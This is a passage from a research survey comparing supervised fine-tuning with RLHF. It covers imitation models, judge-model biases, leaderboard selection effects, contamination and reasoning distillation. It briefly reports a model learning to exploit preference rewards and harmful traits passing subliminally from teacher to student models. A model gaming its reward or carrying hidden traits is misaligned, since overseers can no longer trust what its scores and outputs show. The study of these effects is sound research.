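Gudibande and colleagues note that imitation models take on the weaknesses and biases of the proprietary model they copy. Developers of imitation models also cannot improve on the choices behind the proprietary model, such as how the company collected its human feedback. The researchers add that imitation models are poor tools for some scientific questions, because their training relies on a proprietary model that has not been explained. Those questions include whether SFT needs RLHF.

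In these cases a reader could find the inherited behaviour in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any reference to the trait from the lists. A student model fine-tuned on what was left named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Other traits passed on in the same way, including a tendency to give harmful answers.

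The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model and generally disappeared when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the teacher's parameters have since changed slightly, one small training step on its outputs moves the student's in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. The parameters of models with different starting points don't correspond in this way.

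Alpaca and Vicuna started from LLaMA, while their teachers started from OpenAI's own base models, so this hidden route probably contributed little. What they inherited should be visible in their training examples, and a developer who removed every refusal from the ShareGPT data would expect the model to lose most of its inherited caution. But when a company fine-tunes a new copy of its assistant's base model on the assistant's answers, the new model might pick up traits that RLHF gave the assistant, including unwanted ones such as flattery, even if the company checks every answer.

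### Models trained on text that people wrote

The independence claim needs evidence from models whose training text did not come from an RLHF model. LIMA is the best-known such model, and crowdworkers preferred its answers to Davinci003's more often than the reverse. Its safety results were less impressive. Zhou and colleagues wrote 13 training examples that each paired a toxic or malicious request with a partial or full refusal and the reason for it. They then checked LIMA's responses to 30 sensitive test prompts.

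LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 prompts (80%). It handled six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and 18 of the other 20. It refused a request for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

Thirteen examples written by researchers were therefore enough to make a model refuse some harmful requests without RLHF. But a product that helps with four out of ten malicious requests is not safe, and the sample is so small that the 95% interval for six safe responses in ten runs from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues do not report how Davinci003 or any other RLHF model did on the same 30 prompts, so the result does not show whether LIMA was less safe than those models. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B became more toxic after training on LIMA's examples, so the safer behaviour may also depend on the base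 model.

Thirteen examples is also far fewer than a developer would write for a product. The failures on implied intent suggest that more examples of that kind would help, but Zhou and colleagues tried adding examples only for dialogue.

Dolly and Open Assistant are larger sets that people wrote from scratch. Employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote Dolly's 15,011 examples, which the company released in April 2023 as a basis for commercial products. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant's conversations, and Wang and colleagues used 34,795 examples from that set.

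RLHF may have influenced even these sets indirectly. People wrote Dolly and much of Open Assistant after ChatGPT's release, and some contributors had probably seen how it answered. Zhou and colleagues aimed for the style of a helpful AI assistant, which ChatGPT had done much to define by 2023. This influence is hard to rule out, though it is much weaker than that of training on ChatGPT's text.

### Human-written and distilled data on the same base model

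Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of these sets and on several sets of distilled data, so the base model stays the same while the source of the responses changes. The win rates are against Davinci003, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Training data | Who wrote the responses | Average response, in tokens | Win rate | Toxic outputs | Truthful and informative |
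|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | – | – | – | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Dolly | people | 91 | 13.7% | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Open Assistant | people | 213 | 58.1% | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| Self-instruct | untuned GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0% | 89.3% | 22.4% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci002 | 24 | 8.4% | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Alpaca | Davinci003 | 65 | 21.9% | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 21.9% | 41.2% | 43.9% |
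| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| ShareGPT | various chatbots | 358 | 70.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

A model can have low toxicity without learning from an RLHF teacher. Open Assistant had no such teacher, and its toxicity was 5.2%, lower than that of ChatGPT and of Alpaca and Baize, whose teachers had gone through RLHF. Training the teacher with PPO also did not guarantee a less toxic student. The model trained on answers from Davinci003, which was trained with PPO, was about as toxic as the one trained on answers from Davinci002, which was not.

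The choice of teacher still made a large difference. GPT4-Alpaca, which reuses Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4, cut toxic outputs from 58.1% to 1.2%. Both teachers were RLHF models, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much safety work OpenAI had done by the time it trained GPT-4.

Open Assistant's toxicity result is not very stable, however. LLaMA 7B scored 39.2% when trained on Open Assistant, compared with 5.5% when trained on ShareGPT. LLaMA 13B scored 76.9%, close to its untuned score, when trained on a mixture of four human-written sets that included Open Assistant. Open Assistant made up only 14% of that mixture, so its refusals may have been too rare to have much effect. Tülu, trained on the same mixture plus three sets of GPT outputs, scored 0.1%.

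On truthfulness, the best distilled dataset, ShareGPT, closed 71% of the gap between untuned LLaMA and ChatGPT, which scored 75.2%, compared with 48% for the best human-written dataset, Open Assistant. Some of the higher scores may reflect caution as well as knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave more correct facts on this test but also hedged and declined to answer more often.

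The win rates vary more with the length of the responses than with whether a person or a model wrote them. All three sets with average responses above 150 tokens, including Open Assistant, had win rates of at least 58%, and none of the others exceeded 22%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the SFT model trained on Open Assistant thus beat Davinci003 more than half the time without an RLHF teacher. But Open Assistant differs from Dolly in its prompts, size and use of conversations as well as in response length, so the table can't show which of these differences accounts for the 44-point gap.

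GPT outputs added little to the largest models' measured ability. LLaMA 65B averaged 55.6 on the five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding after training on the human-written mixture, and 55.7 after training on the mixture that also had GPT outputs. But its win rate rose from 43.4% to 61.8%. At 13 billion parameters, the GPT outputs raised the average from 40.1 to 42.9. Most of that gain came from coding, and one of the added datasets consisted of coding examples.

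Wang and colleagues conclude from the preferences of human evaluators that human-written datasets are "lacking" compared with distilled ones. The comparison is unfair to human writers because about 80% of the examples in the human-written mixture came from Flan V2 and a set of worked reasoning problems. Both were built largely from existing language-processing tasks, with responses averaging 31 and 53 tokens, and nobody had written them as answers for a chatbot user. The result shows that the human-written text available in 2023 made worse assistants than ChatGPT's text did, but not whether people paid to write long, careful answers would also have done worse.

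### A developer with no stronger model to copy

A student model's ability is roughly limited by its teacher's, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, so imitation can't produce the best assistant in the world. OpenAI had no stronger assistant to copy in 2022. In its InstructGPT experiments, SFT on contractors' demonstrations improved on GPT-3 but was clearly worse than RLHF. This is the most direct evidence on whether SFT can match RLHF without imitating a model trained with RLHF, and it counts against SFT on a modest set of human-written answers.

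Such a developer could pay for far more demonstrations. Open Assistant suggests that training on text written by people can make a model polite and earn it high ratings from GPT-4. LIMA's safety results suggest that the demonstrations would have to cover a wide range of harmful requests, including those whose harmful purpose is only implied, and someone would have to think of these requests in advance. Developers who use a reward model or graders can look for failures in what the model writes.

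FeedME needs neither PPO nor an outside teacher, but it does need human judgement. A company that already has a good assistant can also use it to write SFT data for the next one. This can carry over much of what RLHF achieved without repeating all the work, though the new model still depends indirectly on the earlier RLHF.

The indirect influence of reinforcement learning is now hard to avoid, even for researchers who want to. OLMo 3's SFT data came largely from models trained with reinforcement learning, and newer base models were probably pretrained on a good deal of chatbot text. Meta assembled LLaMA's pretraining data before ChatGPT existed, so chatbot text in pretraining is less of a concern for the early LLaMA experiments than for most later ones.

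### An experiment to separate inheritance from independence

An experiment could measure both claims if it began with two teachers. Researchers would make one by SFT on human-written demonstrations, and the other by giving a copy of that model RLHF. Both teachers would answer the same prompts. The researchers would then train two copies of another base model by SFT, one on each set of answers. The share of RLHF's effect that SFT passes on would be

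$$\text{share inherited} = \frac{S_{\text{RLHF}} - S_{\text{SFT}}}{T_{\text{RLHF}} - T_{\text{SFT}}}$$

where $T$ is a teacher's score on some test, $S$ is its student's score, and the subscript gives the teacher's training. Suppose that the SFT teacher refuses 50% of harmful requests and the RLHF teacher 90%, while their students refuse 45% and 81%. The students differ by 36 points and the teachers by 40, so SFT has passed on 90% of what RLHF added. Comparing ChatGPT with Vicuna can't give this figure, because there is no student of a ChatGPT without RLHF.

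To test the independence claim, the researchers would train another copy of the teachers' base model only on human-written answers, spending as much on extra answers as the RLHF teacher's comparisons had cost. If this model matched the RLHF teacher in win rate, truthfulness and refusals, SFT alone would have produced the behaviour. The writers would have to work without chatbots, and both base models would need pretraining text from before ChatGPT's release or text carefully filtered to exclude chatbot answers.

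In the main experiment, the students should have a different base model from the teachers, so that they can inherit traits only through the content of the answers. Repeating the experiment with students built on the teachers' base model would show how much more they inherit through the hidden signals that Cloud and colleagues found.

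## What judge ratings and benchmarks can show

Most scores for Alpaca, Vicuna and their successors come from a person or a language model choosing between two answers, and the rest come from tests with known right answers. Both kinds of score have faults that can favour either SFT or RLHF.

### From votes to ratings

In pairwise judging, a judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, which usually counts as half a win. When many models compete, average win rates can mislead, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents will have a high one. Elo-type systems allow for the strength of opponents. They give each model a rating $R$ and link the difference between two ratings to the chance of winning:

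$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is A's win rate against B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where one point in the earlier examples equals about 174 rating points. A win rate of 55% gives $400 \times \log_{10}(0.55/0.45)$, or about 35 points, and 60% gives about 70. If the 55% came from 400 votes, its 95% interval would run from about 50% to 60%, so the lead could be anywhere from almost zero to about 70 points.

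The voting site Chatbot Arena first rated models with the Elo method from chess, which adjusts the ratings after every vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, reports that the site switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes at once, which gave much more stable ratings. Both methods give each model a single number, which cannot show that a model is good at stories but bad at arithmetic.

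### GPT-4 as a judge

When Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, they tested whether a language model could replace human judges. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions. On opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

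The six models ranged from untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and those two are easy to tell apart. Agreement was only about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs, and an SFT model and its preference-trained version may well be that evenly matched.

The agreement rate also doesn't show which model a judge's errors favour, which can matter more than how many errors the judge makes. Suppose people prefer an RLHF model's answers to an SFT model's 60% of the time, and a judge agrees with them on 70% of prompts. If the judge is equally likely to err whichever answer people preferred, it will give the RLHF model a win rate of 54%. If all the errors favour the SFT model, the win rate will be 30%, and if they all favour the RLHF model, it will be 90%.

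Zheng and colleagues tested two biases directly:

| Judge | Same verdict after the answers swapped places | Preferred an answer padded with a repeated list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked each judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. This is a hard test because two answers from the same model are often equally good. They recommend asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if it picks the same answer both times.

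"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 for verbosity bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the reworded copy was placed before the original list. When GPT-4 then judged the padded answers against the originals, it preferred only two of the padded ones. Plain repetition rarely swayed it, but it might still overrate extra length that adds a little content, as the longer answers of PPO-trained models often do.

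The results on whether model judges favour their own answers were inconclusive. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The judges also favoured some other models, and the sample was small. A controlled test would have required rewriting answers in another model's style without changing their quality, which is hard.

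GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly. In 20 comparisons of LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, it made this mistake only three times.

Vicuna-13B's MT-Bench average of 6.39, against 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4, conceals large differences between subjects. Average win rates against the other models show where it fell behind:

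| Category | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 47.5% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Science and technology | 47.0% | 52.8% | 76.6% |
| Writing | 39.7% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
| Roleplay | 39.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Coding | 36.9% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Extraction | 29.2% | 48.8% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning | 20.1% | 32.6% | 49.3% |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% |

Vicuna was six points behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities and 46 points behind in mathematics. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test of only general-knowledge questions. Much of the disagreement over whether Vicuna "matched" ChatGPT could therefore come from the choice of prompts, even with a perfect judge.

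### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the automatic leaderboard, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference model. A simple instruction can greatly change a model's win rate. When researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

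Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

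Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the regression estimates the remaining quantities. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting $\Delta$ to zero, which removes the length term, and averaging the predictions over all 805 instructions.

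Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.2, and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the sum is $-0.4 + 1.2 \times 0.76 = 0.51$, and the predicted win rate is 63%. With equal lengths, the sum is −0.4, and the predicted win rate falls to 40%.

The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Average length, in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
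|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral 7B with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the biggest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, in a broad sense that includes DPO. They suggest that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. If so, the original leaderboard overstated the gains from preference training. SFT can also produce long answers, as it did with Guanaco, which the *QLoRA* team trained by SFT alone. At the bottom of the leaderboard, though, a half-point difference can move a model down many places.

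Length control also made the leaderboard harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed now moved its win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with a p-value of 0.07, this improvement could be due to chance.

Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. If preference training teaches a model to include details that users want, its answers will be both longer and better, and a comparison at equal length will understate the improvement. The raw and corrected win rates measure different things, so researchers should report both.

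### Judges that prefer familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured self-preference with far more data, 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of GPT-4's bias, the largest among the eight judges tested.

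However, a fair judge could produce the same difference. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Many of the votes against GPT-4 will then be mistakes. The judge will agree with 90% of the votes for GPT-4 and 36% of the votes against it, a difference of 0.54. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, so this effect could explain much of the result.

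The study's other finding is more persuasive. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge was itself likely to produce. This was true whether or not the judge had written it. They could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, but newer Llama models showed the same tendency.

A judge's preference for familiar text is a particular problem when evaluating imitation models, because SFT trains them to write like their teacher. If the judge is the teacher or a related model, it may rate the student higher for the resemblance. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of the same base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against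 one another.

The leakage score measures how much higher each judge rates its own student than the two judges rate that student on average. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each would have won about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other's. The score was 16.4% for students of Llama and Gemini but almost exactly zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges rate answers similarly.

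The effect depended heavily on the training method. Li and colleagues also trained students with SFT on human-written answers followed by DPO, where the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's own answers. The leakage score for these students was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for those trained by SFT on the teacher's text. An evaluation with a judge related to the teacher can therefore favour an imitation model over a preference-trained one, even if both learned from that teacher.

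Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so a judge's failure to do so does not rule out bias.

Vicuna's teacher was mostly ChatGPT, and its judge was GPT-4, a related model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model from the teacher's family and to 2.8% when it was more distantly related. Vicuna therefore probably gained little from having a related judge. Its three sizes ranked only 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena.

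A further test compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on pairs that included an answer from a student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's errors favoured the student more often than its opponent, by 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. The original gap may include a general bias towards long or well-formatted answers as well as any bias towards related models.

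### Whether newer judges are better

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges released in 2024 and 2025. The largest bias was towards formatting. When the same content was presented in plain prose and with markdown (headings, bold type and lists), Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the formatted version with a bias of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. GPT-4o's bias was 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time.

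As judges, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions. A length correction that suits one judge could therefore be wrong for another.

Soumik also reports that position bias has become negligible, but the test does not establish this because it used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had found that the judges of 2023 could already recognise identical answers as a tie. Those judges made errors when the answers were similar but not identical.

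The best remedy combined a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and a second verdict with the answers swapped. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but it did not clearly help GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because some correct choices became ties when the verdict changed. The study is by one independent researcher and is inconsistent about whether two or three improvements remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

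### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Human votes avoid the bias that can arise when the judge is a model related to the one being rated, though style can still sway voters. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), published on 3 May 2023, presented the first leaderboard from the voting site of the same name, now called Arena. Vicuna came first, but the site had opened with open models only. A week later, when LMSYS included proprietary models, Vicuna ranked fourth, behind GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5-turbo. LMSYS had built both Vicuna and the site, but the votes were blind.

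By December 2023, LMSYS listed Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which was trained on preference data using direct preference optimization (DPO), as one of the two best open models. Its size and base model also differed from Vicuna's, so its rank does not show how much DPO contributed.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's users ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, near the top and Claude surprisingly low. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the votes and attributed this to GPT-4o-mini's many lists and line breaks and to Claude's refusing slightly too many requests. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced ratings that control for length and markdown, which changed the order. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. These corrections don't remove the effect of refusals. A voter who wanted an answer may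 mark down a justified refusal as readily as a needless one, so votes are a poor measure of reliability on harmful prompts.

The strongest criticism of the site came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who analysed about two million comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's rating. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

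Picking the highest-rated version raises a company's published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating contains random error. To demonstrate this, the team submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the better of two noisy ratings still turns noise into an advantage. LMArena also wrote that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the selective publication of scores.

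The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. In the summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in their main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. The operators objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of quality in the simulation arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

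A rough calculation supports the operators' figure if noise is the only factor. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about six points. The highest rating among 50 equally good models would on average be 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. But if the versions differ, a company can also pick the one that best suits the site's voters, and more votes will not reduce that advantage. The operators regard this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. They promised that after more than ten parallel tests, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

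Singh and colleagues also ran an SFT experiment in which they kept the training budget fixed and raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from none to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators rightly object that ArenaHard is not the Arena and uses no human votes. Win rates still call for caution, because the change in SFT data more than doubled this one with little benefit on other tasks.

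These criticisms mostly concern later competition between companies. Vicuna's ratings from spring 2023 are more vulnerable to the older objections that many prompts were easy and that voters could not check every fact.

### Tests with fixed answers

Tests such as MMLU remove the judge's taste, but they can miss nearly everything that makes an assistant useful. In Zheng and colleagues' results, three models have almost the same MMLU score:

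| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.1 | 6.00 |

MMLU scores a model's answer to a multiple-choice question but not its reply to a follow-up. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" gives an example in which a user asked a multiple-choice question about a central bank buying bonds, then asked for three ways this affected daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna-13B explained the possible effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

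Win rates can't replace these tests either. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws, and found them too lenient towards factual errors.

The main threat to fixed-answer tests is contamination, where test questions get into the training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test. It will score $0.9 \times 40 + 10 = 46\%$. That six-point gain is larger than Vicuna-13B's five-point lead over LLaMA-13B on MMLU.

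When an SFT model and an RLHF model share a base model, contamination from pretraining affects both and largely cancels out in a comparison, but contamination from the tuning data does not. According to Li and colleagues, UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training, includes prompts from TruthfulQA. A model trained on it may therefore do well on TruthfulQA partly because its training data included test questions. Distilled data can give a student model a similar advantage if the teacher model has memorised a test and reproduces its answers in the student's training examples.

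Researchers can search the training data for test questions, but many companies do not publish that data, and a search for exact matches will miss rewordings and translations. Writing new questions after training ends is safer. The same precautions apply to judge-based tests, because anyone can download the prompts for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and tune a model on them.

### What a fair comparison needs

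Besides the shared base model, matched budgets and varied prompts described earlier, a fair comparison of SFT and RLHF models would need:

- direct comparisons of the two models on prompts that neither team used for training or for choosing a version, with ties reported separately;
- enough prompts to detect a modest lead, which means nearly 800 votes without ties for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%;
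- human judges for at least a sample of the closest pairs, and language-model judges unrelated to the teacher or to the source of the preference data;
- both orders of every pair, and win rates with and without corrections for length and formatting;
- reference solutions for mathematics and coding, and enough time and search access for judges to check facts;
- fixed-answer tests written after training, with the base model's score beside the other two;
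- harmless requests alongside the harmful ones, to show whether each refusal was justified;
- results for every version tested, including those the developers decided not to release.

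## Whether imitation transfers ability and generalises

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers transferred ChatGPT's style but almost none of its ability. SFT has since produced large gains on tests with right answers, using much stronger base models and teacher models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers still disagree about how well a tuned model generalises to tasks and instructions unlike those in its training data.

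Most of the newer work compares SFT with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards rather than RLHF, but some of the findings also apply to the comparison with RLHF. Results about SFT itself, such as which skills a student model can copy, don't depend on the method it is compared with. Both kinds of reinforcement learning also train a model on its own outputs, so any benefit of doing so should appear in both.

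Findings that depend on the reward carry over less well, because a program that checks sums is much harder to exploit than a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives this as a reason for using no learned reward model on reasoning problems. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek added preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that the model could learn to exploit them. But verifiable rewards alone don't make a good assistant. R1-Zero, which was trained only with them, had a length-controlled win rate of 24.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 87.6% for the finished R1, which also went through SFT and preference training.

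### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand conversational examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT.

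DeepSeek next had R1 generate roughly 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. It used only SFT, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve these models further. DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B-Base to see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier competition maths (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
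|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The student trained by SFT scored higher on every test and came within eight points of its teacher on AIME. A confident tone does not raise scores on these tests, so the claim that imitation copies only style is wrong for reasoning.

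Reinforcement learning had produced the teacher, so the result does not show that SFT is the better method in general. In each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. The student benefited from the results of such a search without having to repeat it. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

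The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the science questions it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. Methods of reasoning seem to pass to a small student more easily than facts do, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining.

Qwen2.5's pretraining text may already have included reasoning by other models, which would weaken the comparison. DeepSeek therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the assistant Qwen's developers had made. Reinforcement learning can evidently develop these skills without text from other reasoning models to copy.

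### What written reasoning adds

Unlike ChatGPT's answers of 2023, R1's outputs include the working, with its false starts and checks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured how much this matters. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with the right answer. Each solution had a long stretch of working followed by a tidy explanation. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the full solutions and another on the explanations alone.

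They also tried two other sets of about the same size. One paired the same problems with human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. The other came from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and included the model's working.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following rules (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
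| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with working | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Maths, explanations only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Maths, human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with working | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Nearly all of the gain on AIME came from the step-by-step working in the training examples. Training on mathematics also improved performance in programming and science, which the examples did not cover. A developer who tested only the explanations or the human-written solutions as training data would have concluded, as many did in 2023, that imitation adds little ability.

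The Countdown result is the most informative because the number game contains almost no competition mathematics, yet training on it raised the student's AIME score by 27 points. The student must have learned a general habit of trying something, checking it and going back, and applied it to mathematics learned in pretraining. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the common view that SFT mainly unlocks abilities and does not add them. The Countdown result supports this view, though a 27-point gain is much more than a change of format.

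Weaker base models had less existing ability for fine-tuning to bring out. Training on Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while training on the worked mathematics examples raised it to 16.7%. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on those examples, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little on any test and got worse on some. It kept writing very long answers, as if it had copied the form of reasoning without learning to reason. The 2023 verdict therefore still holds when the base model is too weak for the data.

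### A thousand reasoning examples

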